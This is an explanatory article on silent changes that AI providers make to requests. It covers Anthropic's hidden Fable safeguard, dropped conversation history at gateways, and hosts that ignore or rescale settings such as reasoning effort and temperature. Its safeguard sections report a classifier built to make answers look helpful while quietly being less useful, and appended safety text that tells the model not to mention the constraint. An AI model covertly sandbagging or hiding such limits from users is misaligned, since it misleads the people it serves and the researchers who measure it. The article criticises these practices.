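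Anthropic most likely hid the fourth safeguard so that it could launch sooner. It had spent months on its visible safeguards, and it said in its apology that making such safeguards robust "takes time to get right". Launching sooner is an understandable commercial reason for hiding the safeguard, but a weaker one than a claim that it could only work in secret.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that, with the safeguards visible, users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Any increase may be partly temporary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that the new model's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, although they still block some harmless work.

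### What users lose when a safeguard is hidden

Ready runs a small travel app and had trained a custom model to rank its search results. If Claude gave bad advice about that model, Ready would not know whether Claude was confused, the problem had no solution or a hidden policy had taken effect. Ready argues that the boundary between frontier AI and ordinary products, such as a travel app's ranking model, shifts over time. CLIP, a model that links images with text, was frontier research five years ago, and Ready now fine-tunes it for a travel startup. Anthropic gave examples of what it would restrict but did not clearly define the limits.

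Users can report a false alarm more easily when they can see it. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it asked people to report mistakes through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form. These are little use to someone who doesn't know that a classifier flagged their request. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, so it could have searched for errors itself. But its reviewers would have had no complaints to show them where to look, and they might not have known what a user was trying to build.

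A hidden safeguard can also expand without anyone outside the company noticing. At launch, Anthropic had Fable visibly fall back to Opus on most requests related to biology and chemistry, and thezvi described the range of affected questions as sometimes comically broad. Users could see the fallback and complain about it. If it had been hidden, biologists might have concluded that Fable was bad at biology.

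Researchers who measure models would have had a similar problem. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos scored 88%, though they have the same weights. Anthropic could identify a likely cause because 20.9% of Fable's trials triggered a safety refusal, and Opus finished those tasks. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen a lower score and no refusals, and might have published that score as the model's own.

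The safeguards also harm users whose requests were not changed. A developer who gets a strange answer about machine learning now has one more possible cause to consider, however unlikely. In thezvi's view, this harm outweighs the benefit of narrow targeting, and having 3% of queries come from people worried about sabotage is far worse than visibly downgrading 0.3% of queries. The numbers are hypothetical, but the comparison seems right. A visible downgrade somewhat reduces the quality of one answer, and Opus 4.8 is a good model, whereas suspicion can make every answer on the subject less useful.

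The invisible safeguards also conflicted with what Anthropic asks of Claude. In its published constitution for the model, Anthropic tells Claude to be open when it declines to help, and says it is dishonest to pass off a watered-down answer as full effort. Those rules govern Claude's own choices, so they did not formally bind the company, but a user who trusted Claude to follow them would have been misled.

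As thezvi points out, every AI company inhibits some kinds of answer in ways that users cannot see, for example to keep models from producing sexual or violent material. This is one defence of the safeguards, but a classifier that weakens only certain requests affects testing differently from training that applies to everyone. Such training is part of the model people are testing, so if it makes the model worse at some task, a benchmark will show that, and the result will hold for other users too. With the classifier, the model can perform well in a test and badly in the work the test was supposed to predict.

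Many of the critics objected to the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the loss of access "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the limits would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

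Making the safeguard visible does little to answer these objections. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. By contrast, thezvi thought a company may reasonably refuse to help competitors build rival products, and considered the matter mostly settled once users could see the refusals. Someone can accept Anthropic's right to refuse and still think it should have to tell users when it does.

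### Safety text added to flagged prompts

Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind, but the company had already described a gentler way of changing prompts in an August 2025 post about its safeguards. Anthropic said that if a classifier suspects someone is trying to produce spam or malware, it can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the answer.

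API users had reported finding such text before that. The best-known version was an instruction for Claude, appended to flagged prompts, to answer ethically and without sexual content, and not to mention the constraint. These reports rely on text that users got the model to repeat, so they have the same weakness as the accounts of GPT-5's hidden prompt. However, many users recovered nearly the same sentence.

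Text added only to flagged prompts is harder to find than a sentence added to every prompt. The OpenRouter scan used messages such as a single letter, which no safety classifier would flag. An endpoint could pass that test and still add a paragraph to a question about malware. A tester would have to send requests that trigger the classifier to find it. An instruction not to mention the constraint also makes the model's denial weak evidence that nothing was added.

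Fable's safeguard also had a different purpose. It was supposed to produce answers that still looked helpful but were less useful for the job, so a developer could build on one for weeks without noticing. An instruction to leave out sexual content changes what the answer contains, and the user can often see that something is missing.

### Disclosed and still silent

Anthropic did disclose the Fable safeguard in the card before any outsider had reported finding it. The company deserves some credit for this, because it might have avoided the whole controversy by leaving the clause out. The disclosure was also useful, since a company training its own models could read the card and choose another assistant.

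But the change was still silent to clients, because Anthropic documented it without signalling when it applied. Someone who had read all 319 pages would know that Anthropic weakened some answers but could not tell whether it had weakened theirs. Most users would not know that any answers were weakened, since the launch post promised notices for the three topics it listed and did not mention the fourth, which had none.

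The documentation has also changed since. The changelog records that Anthropic replaced an earlier version of the safeguards but omits that it was invisible. The revised Section 1.5 no longer includes the three methods or the 0.03% estimate, which are still available mainly because Willison, thezvi and others copied them. A researcher who used Fable on 10 June and later consulted the current card to explain an odd result could easily miss that the safeguards were invisible at the time.

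By September, there was little public mention of the subject. The Fable 5.1 card has no section on novel safeguards, and its summary and introduction give biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas but don't mention frontier model development. Anthropic may have dropped the restriction or stopped listing it as new. Developers can tell from the response when a request triggers a visible safeguard.

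## Conversation history dropped without notice

A provider can also change a request by leaving part of it out. This is most likely in long conversations, because the client sends the whole history again with each new message. If every exchange takes 300 tokens, the tenth request contains about 3,000 tokens and the hundredth about 30,000. The bill grows faster than the conversation, since the client pays for the first exchange a hundred times. For exchanges of $m$ tokens each, the total input over $n$ requests is about

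$$m \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

which comes to 1.5 million tokens after a hundred exchanges. A gateway that billed for the whole conversation but forwarded only the recent part could keep the difference.

### When a conversation no longer fits

A conversation may exceed the model's own length limit or one that the host or gateway has set. The server can then return an error, drop the oldest turns, drop turns from the middle, or replace part of the conversation with a summary.

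Suppose a passenger opens a chat with the railway's help desk by writing "I use a wheelchair, so only suggest step-free stations", then plans a long trip. The system message takes 20 tokens, the first exchange 100, each later exchange 300 and each new question 40. The host accepts 4,000 tokens of input. The 14th request fits, at 3,760 tokens, but the 15th, at 4,060, exceeds the limit.

If the host returns an error, the railway's program can detect the problem and cut some old timetables itself. If the host drops the oldest turns, it removes the first exchange and the request shrinks to 3,960 tokens. The model then no longer receives the message about the wheelchair, and its answer may well include a change at a station that has only stairs. If the host cuts from the middle, the wheelchair message stays, but the cut may remove the date of the return journey. If the host substitutes a summary,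 the model receives the wheelchair information only if the summary includes it.

A developer would struggle to trace this mistake. The program did send the wheelchair message in the 15th request, so it appears in the railway's log. The model might also keep suggesting step-free stations for a while, because many appear in the earlier answers still in its context. The safest place for such a requirement is the system message, which some servers keep when they drop other text.

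A server can also drop text based on relevance. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes a setting that splits the client's documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant ones until the text fits. The setting never drops the last few messages of the chat, and the API returns an error if those don't fit.

### A memory test on ten gateways

Lin and colleagues looked for dropped history with GateScope, a tool that tests gateways from the outside. They ran it on ten commercial gateways, which they identify only by the first and last letters of each name. They found no disclosure of practices of this kind in the gateways' public documents.

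The test was a scripted conversation of 25 turns, which the researchers ran five times for each model on each gateway. In the first turn, they told the model that it was a toy expert and that its favourite toy was LEGO. Eight turns about plastics followed. They asked the model for its professional identity in turn 10 and changed its favourite toy to Transformers in turn 11. After twelve turns about electric vehicles, including a battery-charging calculation, they asked for its identity and current favourite toy in turns 24 and 25.

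They also recorded the `system_fingerprint`, a code in the response that typically changes when the host replaces the model, and the cache rate, the share of input tokens that the host reports as cached. When a request begins with the same tokens as a recent one, the host can reuse its earlier work on them. A growing conversation normally has the same beginning every time, so much of it should come from the cache. Switching models prevents this reuse, because one model can't use another's cached work.

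The table shows how many of the five runs passed each checkpoint.

| Model and route | Turn 10 | Turn 24 | Turn 25 | Fingerprints | Cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, official API | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o, o\*er | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o, b\*ie | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o, o\*ey | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, a\*yi | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, official API | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 40.3% |
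| GPT-4o mini, o\*ey | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, a\*yi | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5.3% |

With GPT-4o, nine of the ten gateways passed at least three of five runs at both late checkpoints. The exception was a\*yi, which Lin and colleagues suggest may have switched to less capable models or silently truncated the conversation.

### Dropped turns or a different model?

GPT-4o mini passed turn 24 in only one run of five on its official API, with no gateway involved, which is a problem for any test that treats forgetting as a sign of dropped text. On their official APIs, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite passed every run at turn 10 and none at turns 24 and 25, and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed all 15 checks. Some of these may not be memory failures, because a model asked for its professional identity after a long talk about batteries may answer that it is an AI.

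The scores for GPT-4o on a\*yi (3, 1 and 2) are also similar to those of the official GPT-4o mini (5, 1 and 2). A gateway that sold the small model under the large one's name could get this result without dropping any conversation history. GateScope's other main test gives some support for that explanation. It sends single questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and uses a classifier trained on official answers to identify which model replied. The classifier labelled 98% of the official API's answers as GPT-4o's, but only 62% of a\*yi's.

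The mixed scores don't fit a simple truncation rule very well either. Every run followed the same script, so a fixed limit should have dropped roughly the same turns each time, but some of a\*yi's runs passed and some failed at all three checkpoints. Given the four fingerprints, a more natural explanation is that the gateway sent requests to several places, which may have run different models or had different limits.

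The strongest evidence for dropped history comes from another model, GPT-5 mini. The official version passed all 15 checks, and a\*yi's version passed none. Yet on single questions the classifier recognised 86% of a\*yi's answers as GPT-5 mini's, close to the 90% for the official API. The gateway therefore seems to have answered single questions with the right model, or something very like it. It could have dropped the early turns of long conversations, but the single-question results can't rule out that it sent those conversations to a cheaper model instead.

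These conversations were probably far too short to exceed the model's own context window, which would have forced some text to be dropped. Lin and colleagues' billing data for the same script show that GPT-4o received 139,025 input tokens per conversation through the official API. That is an average of about 5,600 tokens for each of the 25 requests, with perhaps 11,000 in the last one if the requests grew steadily. GPT-4o's documented window is 128,000 tokens. A gateway that dropped the first turn would have needed a hidden limit of a few thousand tokens.

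Such a limit should also have reduced the input count. Two of a\*yi's five GPT-4o runs had failed by turn 10. If the gateway had capped those two conversations from then on, their total input would have fallen by over a third, and the average for all five runs by about 15%. The reported total was 137,475 tokens, only 1% below the official figure. This is evidence against truncation, unless a\*yi reported the tokens it received rather than those it forwarded.

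The token totals are hard to reconcile with the conversation. The billing data lists 201,060 output tokens for the official API. If the answers were of similar length and the client had sent them all back as history, the input would have been about 2.4 million tokens. Either the test client didn't send the answers back, or the totals don't describe complete conversations. The estimates of length and of the missing 15% are therefore rough at best.

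In the paper's GPT-4o results on mathematics questions, every response time listed for a\*ix, including the fastest, median and slowest, is half the official API's, apart from rounding. For b\*ie, every time is 2.24 times the official API's. Independent measurements would not produce such constant ratios. Multiplying every time by a constant would also leave the relative spread unchanged, but the paper gives it as 0.25 for a\*ix and 0.63 for the official API. The paper contains no explanation. Although these problems are in the timing data rather than the memory test, someone should repeat the memory test before anyone relies on it.

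The metadata clues are also weaker than they look. A host can change its fingerprint by updating its software, and several of the tested models return no fingerprint. The gateway o\*ey reported a cache rate of zero for every model, so it probably doesn't pass the figure on. It also charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied, though customers can at least check that discrepancy from an invoice.

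With GPT-4o mini, o\*ey did better on the memory test than the official API. It may have served a stronger model, but dropping the turns about plastics and batteries could also have raised its score, because the model would have had less to distract it from the toys. A gateway that shortens conversations can therefore score well on a memory test.

A better test would be to place a random code word in the first message and lengthen the conversation until the model could no longer repeat the word. If that happened at almost exactly the same token count every time, dropped text would be the likely cause, because weak recall would probably fail more gradually.

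### A limit that OpenAI had not documented

Some developers found this kind of sharp cutoff in OpenAI's own API when they set truncation to "auto", which is supposed to drop the oldest items only once the input exceeds the context window.

In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes sending GPT-5.2 about 100,000 tokens of text with this setting on. The model accepts up to 272,000 input tokens, according to another forum member, so the whole text should have fit, but the input token count in the response was only 72,019.

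Another member reproduced the effect with OpenAI's token-counting service, which accepts the same setting. A text of 700,000 characters came to 136,958 tokens with truncation disabled and 72,002 with it set to "auto". The member then split the same amount of text into separate messages:

| Messages | Tokens, truncation disabled | Tokens, "auto" |
|---|---|---|
| One of 700,000 characters | 136,406 | 72,002 |
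| One of 400,000 and one of 300,000 | 136,414 | 130,465 |
| Two of 350,000 | 136,414 | 136,414 |

The limit evidently applied to each message, not to the whole conversation. In the middle row, the longer message had 77,951 tokens and lost 5,949, which again left 72,002. A long chat made of short messages would never reach this limit, which may be why few people had noticed it. A developer who pasted in a whole book would lose a large part of it.

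By choosing "auto", the developer had agreed to some truncation, but only the kind described in the documentation, where the API drops whole items and only when the window is full. One participant pointed out that the count could be wrong and the model could still be receiving everything. Nobody in the thread ruled this out by asking the model about the missing text.

OpenAI's description of "auto" has also changed. An older version, in OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, said the API would drop items from the middle of the conversation. The wheelchair message would be fairly safe under that description but among the first dropped under the current one. *Documentation issues*, a forum post, quotes the older wording and says it "makes no sense", because truncating something normally means cutting off its end. OpenAI now marks the setting as deprecated. Open Responses, the shared API format,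 lets each service decide how "auto" truncates.

### Dropping the middle, dropping the oldest and writing a summary

OpenRouter cuts from the middle because models attend less to the middle of a long text. Its compression fits conversations into a model's context window and also handles limits on the number of messages. If a conversation has more messages than a model allows, OpenRouter keeps half of the allowed number from the start and half from the end.

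Compression also affects which models OpenRouter considers. When it is on, the gateway first looks for models whose context window is at least half the combined size of the request and its expected answer. A request that needs 10,000 tokens in total can therefore go to a model with room for 5,000 and lose about half its content. When compression is off, a request that exceeds the model's window fails with an error. Losing some content to avoid an error is reasonable for casual chat, and OpenRouter says the feature suits cases that don't need perfect recall. But compression is on by default for models with the smallest windows, where conversations need cutting soonest.

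Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, bases its default context limit on the graphics card's memory. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the default is 4,000 tokens on a card with less than 24 GiB, 32,000 on a card with 24 to 48 GiB and 256,000 above that. Ollama's *FAQ* still gives the default as 4,096 for all users. A conversation with the same model can therefore fit within the limit on one machine and lose part of its history on another. Ollama recommends at least 64,000 tokens for coding tools and agents, far more than most home computers get by default. It sets models hosted in its own cloud to their maximum context length.

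According to its source code, a 2025 version of Ollama handles a conversation that exceeds the context limit by keeping the system messages, the latest message and as many of the most recent earlier messages as fit. When it drops something, it writes a line to a debug log, which most users never see, and the model answers as usual. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a course on running models locally, describes the same behaviour and mentions a proposal to turn the log line into a warning. Users can turn on the log if they run Ollama on their own machine, but not if they use it through someone else's server.

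The newest approach is to summarize earlier context, which providers call compaction. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer it as an opt-in feature. In OpenAI's version, once the conversation crosses a threshold set by the client, the server replaces earlier context with a compaction item, removes what it no longer needs and continues with the answer. The item appears in the response, so the client can see when compaction happened. But the item is encrypted, so the client can't check whether it mentions the wheelchair. OpenAI's separate endpoint for compacting on request is safer in this respect, because OpenAI says it returns all the user's messages followed by the compaction item.

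Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a similar design, in which the response includes a compaction block containing the summary. When the client sends that block back, the API ignores everything before it. By default, compaction starts at 150,000 input tokens, according to a copy of Anthropic's code in Supermodel Tools' *beta_compact_20260112_edit_param.py* (2026). A developer can add instructions for the summary, such as "keep all accessibility requirements", and can have the API pause after writing it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer version, from September 2026, for applications that need to control when compaction happens.

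| Feature | Documented | Signalled | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "auto" truncation | Yes, except for the limit on single messages | Only by a lower token count | Yes, off by default |
| OpenRouter, compression | Yes | Only if the client asks for routing details | Yes, but on by default for windows up to 8,192 tokens |
| Ollama, dropping old messages | The default limits are; the method is in the source code | No, only in a debug log | Users can raise the limit |
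| OpenAI, compaction | Yes | Yes, with an encrypted item | Yes, off by default |
| Anthropic, compaction | Yes | Yes, with a summary block | Yes, off by default |

LiteLLM's *Context Compression (Compresr)* describes how an administrator can turn on compression for a whole team without any change to the team's programs. The gateway adds a header to the response to confirm that it compressed the request. Compression is optional, but the administrator can make that choice for the team, so a developer who never looks at response headers could still not know why a document is missing.

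Even a client designed to stay within the context limit can exceed it, because the limit depends on how the client accesses the model. According to Nous Research's *Context Compression and Caching*, GPT-5.5 has a window of 1.05 million tokens through OpenAI's API, 400,000 through GitHub Copilot and 272,000 through a ChatGPT login for OpenAI's coding tool Codex. A program that looks up the limit by the model's name alone may send nearly four times the allowed number of tokens.

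### What token counts and finish reasons reveal

The input token count is the most useful field for finding dropped text. In the railway's chat, the 15th, 16th and 17th requests contain 4,060, 4,360 and 4,660 tokens. If the host drops the oldest turns and counts what is left, it reports 3,960 for all three. A count that stops rising while the conversation continues is a clear sign of dropped text, and the client can notice it without the exact tokeniser.

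Dropped messages won't show up in the reported token count if the host counts the tokens before it drops any. A gateway that bills by the token has a financial reason to count first, and could defend the number as the size of the request it received. Added text can also hide a loss, because the total stays the same if a host removes a 100-token exchange and inserts a 100-token instruction. In a conversation of 50,000 tokens, a single missing message is easy to overlook unless the client compares every count with its own.

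The finish reason records why the model stopped writing, so it can't be used to detect lost input. A model that has lost half of the conversation can still write a complete answer, and the API will report a normal stop. The field is useful when the answer is cut short. OpenAI's Responses API, for example, marks such a response as incomplete and can give the output limit as the reason. But if a gateway shortens a finished answer afterwards, it may pass on the original finish reason unchanged.

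The number of cached tokens can reveal dropped messages even when the total token count doesn't. When a host drops the oldest messages, the request no longer begins with the same tokens as the last one, so the host can't reuse as much work. OpenAI's *Class RealtimeTruncation*, which describes truncation in its voice API, warns of this effect. A cut in the middle would reduce reuse less, since everything before the gap still matches. A low cache rate could therefore result from dropped turns or an expired cache as easily as from the model switching that GateScope uses it to detect. OpenAI now lists a diagnostic field that gives a reason for a cache miss, though a client behind a gateway would need the gateway to pass it on.

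All these checks require the client to have its own copy of the conversation. Some APIs store it instead, so the client sends only the new message and an identifier. Oracle's *Using Short-Term Memory Compaction for Conversations* describes a service that automatically compacts stored conversations once someone enables the feature. A client that keeps no transcript can't calculate how many tokens to expect.

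Stored conversations can also lose text by accident. In *OpenAIConversationsSession loses prior assistant items on gpt-5.4 / gpt-5.5*, a developer reports that OpenAI saved each of the model's answers correctly and then lost earlier ones between turns. This happened only with certain models, on otherwise identical software. *`responses` corrupts previous conversations `assistant` item* describes damage to a stored answer even though the developer had set truncation to "disabled". Both problems look like bugs, which that setting does not prevent.

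The response can include text that the model never received. In *Content truncated*, a customer of the host Groq describes a tool that returned long call transcripts. The output was complete when the customer called the tool directly, but when Groq called it for the model, the model received a shortened version ending with a note that the full output was available in the response. The missing part contained some of the fields the model needed. The same tool and prompt worked without truncation on OpenAI's API.

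## Settings that hosts ignore, replace or rescale

A host can pass a conversation to the model in full but run the model with settings other than those the client chose. The best-documented example comes from the launch of gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025 for anyone to download and host. According to ndurner's *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released*, Romain Huet of OpenAI warned developers at the launch that correctness could vary between hosts because they had implemented the model differently.

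### The same exam on eleven hosts

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested the hosts with the 2025 AIME, a 30-question mathematics exam for American high school students. It ran the exam 32 times on each host, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores on 15 August and on 20 August, after some hosts had made fixes.

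| Host | 15 August | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

Each question is worth 3.3 points, so a typical run got 28 questions right on the leading hosts and 24 on Azure. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, an open-source program that many hosts use to serve models. That version ignored the `reasoning_effort` field, so every request ran at medium effort, whatever the client had asked for. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure caught up with the leading hosts.

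OpenAI's own tests support the explanation. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model averages 92.5% on this exam at high effort and 80.0% at medium. The exact match with Azure's score is partly luck, since OpenAI's figure is an average and Azure's is a median, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

An ignored setting can't explain CompactifAI's result of 36.7%, which is well below the 50.4% that OpenAI reports for low effort. The company sells compressed copies of open models, which it advertises as retaining the original accuracy. Its customers were therefore getting a changed model, whether or not their requests were also changed.

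Amazon's score is harder to explain, and Willison had found no account of what went wrong. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner reports that Amazon scored 6.3 points below the leading host on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 10 points below it on the AIME. In OpenAI's tests, reducing effort from high to medium lowered scores by 7 points on GPQA Diamond and 12.5 on the AIME. The drops are similar, so Amazon may have lost the effort setting too. But ndurner also reports inconsistent outputs that other hosts did not produce, which suggests some other fault.

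### What a lost effort setting costs

How much a model's score drops at medium reasoning effort instead of high depends heavily on the task. These are OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-120b, in per cent. The first three tests were run without tools.

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
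| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 |
| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service with tools) | 49.4 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| HealthBench Consensus (health conversations) | 90.6 | 90.8 | 89.9 |

When effort drops from high to medium, the share of wrong answers on the AIME rises from 7.5% to 20%. The general knowledge score falls by two points, and the health score rises slightly. A company running an ordinary chatbot on Azure could easily have missed the change, while one using the model for mathematics was getting nearly three times as many errors.

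Ignoring the effort setting can also make it look as if the host has replaced the model. On the AIME, gpt-oss-20b scores 91.7% at high effort, while gpt-oss-120b scores 80% at medium. A customer who compared the smaller model on another host with the larger one on Azure might have concluded that Azure was secretly serving a cheaper model, even though it was using the correct weights.

Counting input tokens wouldn't help a customer much in detecting a changed effort setting. The gpt-oss models take their effort level from a line in the system prompt, and a host that writes "medium" there instead of "high" probably leaves the token count unchanged. The length of the output is more revealing because the model reasons for longer at higher effort, but customers can't rely on every host to count reasoning tokens properly. A post on Google's developer forum, *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas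 always returned as 0?*, shows a response from Google's hosted copy that contains reasoning but has a reasoning token count of zero.

Hosts still differ more than a year after the launch. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* now compares 15 of them with a reference endpoint, using tests of tool calling, expert questions and reasoning over long documents. On what appears to be this measure, Amazon scores 104% of the reference and Azure 97%, while Together scores 81% and Google Vertex 78%. Together was among the leaders on the AIME in 2025, but that test is too different from these for a direct comparison. The index measures how well each endpoint performs and does not show whether settings, templates or something else caused a shortfall.

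### How a setting gets lost

Suppose the railway's help desk sends a complicated journey to gpt-oss-120b and sets the request's `reasoning_effort` field to "high". If the host's software doesn't support that field, it can return an error or ignore the field. If it ignores the field, the part of the software that builds the prompt never receives the setting and uses its default, medium. The model then runs at medium effort, and the railway gets a normal-looking itinerary, perhaps with a missed connection.

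Sometimes the client drops the setting before sending the request. In *BYOK does not send the "reasoning_effort" parameter for GPT-5.6 models*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that the editor left out this field when they chose high or maximum effort for a model behind a custom address, so the effort selector did nothing. The user found the omission by putting a small program between the editor and OpenAI to read the traffic; without it, OpenAI would probably have seemed to be at fault.

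Serving software can also accept a setting that it has no code to apply. One developer was using a Qwen model to extract data from images of documents, and on crowded pages the model sometimes kept reasoning until it ran out of output tokens, without producing any data. The developer tried to cap the reasoning with a token budget but, according to their post on vLLM's forum, vLLM accepted the value through a catch-all field for extra arguments and ignored it. The developer was running vLLM directly and could list the settings it recognised, which a customer of a hosted API usually can't do.

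Gateways make the problem less predictable, because they choose a host for each request. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, by default OpenRouter can send a request to a host that doesn't support all of the client's settings, and the host ignores the ones it doesn't know. If the request sets tools, the response format or verbosity, OpenRouter sends it only to hosts that support that setting. If none of the model's hosts do, the request still goes ahead and the host ignores the setting.

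Temperature, top-k and reasoning effort are not on that short list. By default, OpenRouter chooses at random among the hosts with the best combination of price, speed and reliability, sending more requests to the better ones. If a host with 80% of the traffic applies top-k and the others ignore it, one request in five runs without it. A developer who gets a strange result and repeats the request may reach a different host and find nothing wrong.

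A client can prevent some of this by setting `require_parameters` to true, which excludes hosts that don't support every setting in the request. The option is off by default, and it depends on OpenRouter having correct information about each host. Azure presumably believed that it supported reasoning effort, so the option probably wouldn't have protected anyone from the old version of vLLM.

LiteLLM drops unsupported settings only if someone enables that option. A separate option removes chosen settings even if LiteLLM lists them as supported by the model. It can also remove parts of a tool definition, such as the sample inputs a developer wrote to show the model how to use the tool. An administrator can configure either option for one model on a shared gateway, so the developer may not know that the samples were removed. Another option forwards a named setting unchanged even if LiteLLM would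 otherwise treat it as unsupported.

Its documentation illustrates dropping with `response_format`, a field that clients use to ask for structured data. If the host never receives the field, the model may answer in ordinary prose, and the client's program may crash when it tries to read the answer as data. The developer still gets an error, but later and in a less obvious place.

### When a temperature of 1.0 means 0.3

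DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept the temperature that clients sent for its V3-0324 model but put it on a different scale. DeepSeek ran the model at 0.3 in its own website and app, and noticed that many API users left the temperature at the default of 1.0. It therefore made an API temperature of 1.0 run the model at 0.3. For API temperatures from 0 to 1, the model card, *DeepSeek V3 0324*, gives the formula

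$$T_{\text{model}} = 0.3 \times T_{\text{api}}$$

At a temperature of 1.0, the three possible words in the railway example have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.3, the probabilities are about 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001, so the least likely word appears about once in 800 tries instead of once in 11. The difference compounds over a whole answer. If the model made 20 such choices in a row, it would pick the top word every time in about 48% of answers at 0.3, but in only 0.03% at 1.0.

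The railway's temperature of 0.7 would become 0.21, and the top word's probability would rise from 77% to 99%. That is probably an improvement for timetable questions, but a problem for someone who wants 20 different slogans and keeps getting the same one. Raising the temperature to 1.0 wouldn't help much, because the model would still run at only 0.3.

The conversion also makes it harder to compare hosts. Anyone can download this model, and another host may well apply the temperature as sent. A researcher who sends 1.0 to both would get far more varied answers from the other host and might suspect a damaged or substituted model. The researcher would need to send the other host 0.3 for a fair comparison.

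DeepSeek had a good reason to lower the default, because most people who leave the temperature at 1.0 have not thought about it. Lowering it only for requests that omit the temperature would have been more transparent, since anyone who deliberately chose 1.0 would then get it. But that would have missed requests from the many programs and gateways that fill in 1.0 automatically, which a host can't distinguish from deliberate ones. DeepSeek published the formula, but on the card for the downloadable model, where an API customer could easily miss it.

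Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, went further and fixed the values. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that users had reported odd benchmark scores since the release of Kimi K2 Thinking, and that the company traced a significant portion of them to misused sampling parameters. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering. The announcement doesn't make clear whether a request for a temperature of 0.7 gets an error or runs at 1.0. Running it at 1.0 without telling the client would be a silent change, even if it improved the answer.

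### Moonshot's tests of other hosts

Other companies host Moonshot AI's Kimi models from the published weights. *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes a public test that Moonshot released for these hosts in 2025. The test sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. It concentrates on tool calls because Kimi K2 is meant for agents, which use tools constantly.

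One measure is whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as the reference. The verifier combines two shares into a single score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the host's tool calls made on requests where the reference also called a tool, and $R$ is the share of the reference's tool calls that the host matched. The other measure is how many of the host's calls have all the required fields in the right format. The table shows some results for K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025.

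| Host | Tool calls | Correctly formatted | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (reference) | 1,958 | 100% | 76% on average when rerun |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% | at least 73% |
| Google Vertex | 1,945 | 85.8% | at least 73% |
| Together | 1,893 | 84.6% | at least 73% |
| Novita | 1,778 | 96.5% | 72.2% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.1% | 68.1% |

Moonshot's own API scores 76% when compared with itself, because the model's choices vary from run to run. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 73%, and only Novita and Chutes fell short. For the earlier K2 0905 model, the pass mark was 80%. Groq scored 69.5% even though it formatted every tool call correctly, and Nebius scored 50.6%, with about half as many tool calls as the reference.

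The $F_1$ score penalises hosts only lightly for calling tools too often. A host that called a tool on all 4,000 requests would match all 1,958 of the reference's calls and score about 66%. Chutes did nearly that and scored 68.1%. Calling tools indiscriminately lowers a host's score by only about ten points, but calling too few can lower it far more, as Nebius's score shows. Moonshot also set the pass mark by its own judgement, so Novita's failure by less than one point doesn't mean much.

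The formatting results are more informative. For K2 0905, four hosts formatted between 72% and 73% of their calls correctly, while every other host except Nebius was above 96%. This split suggests a common cause. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang scored 76% and 73% when Moonshot tested them directly. Moonshot advises hosts to add guided encoding, which stops the model from writing anything that breaks the required format, and the weaker hosts may have been running standard software without it.

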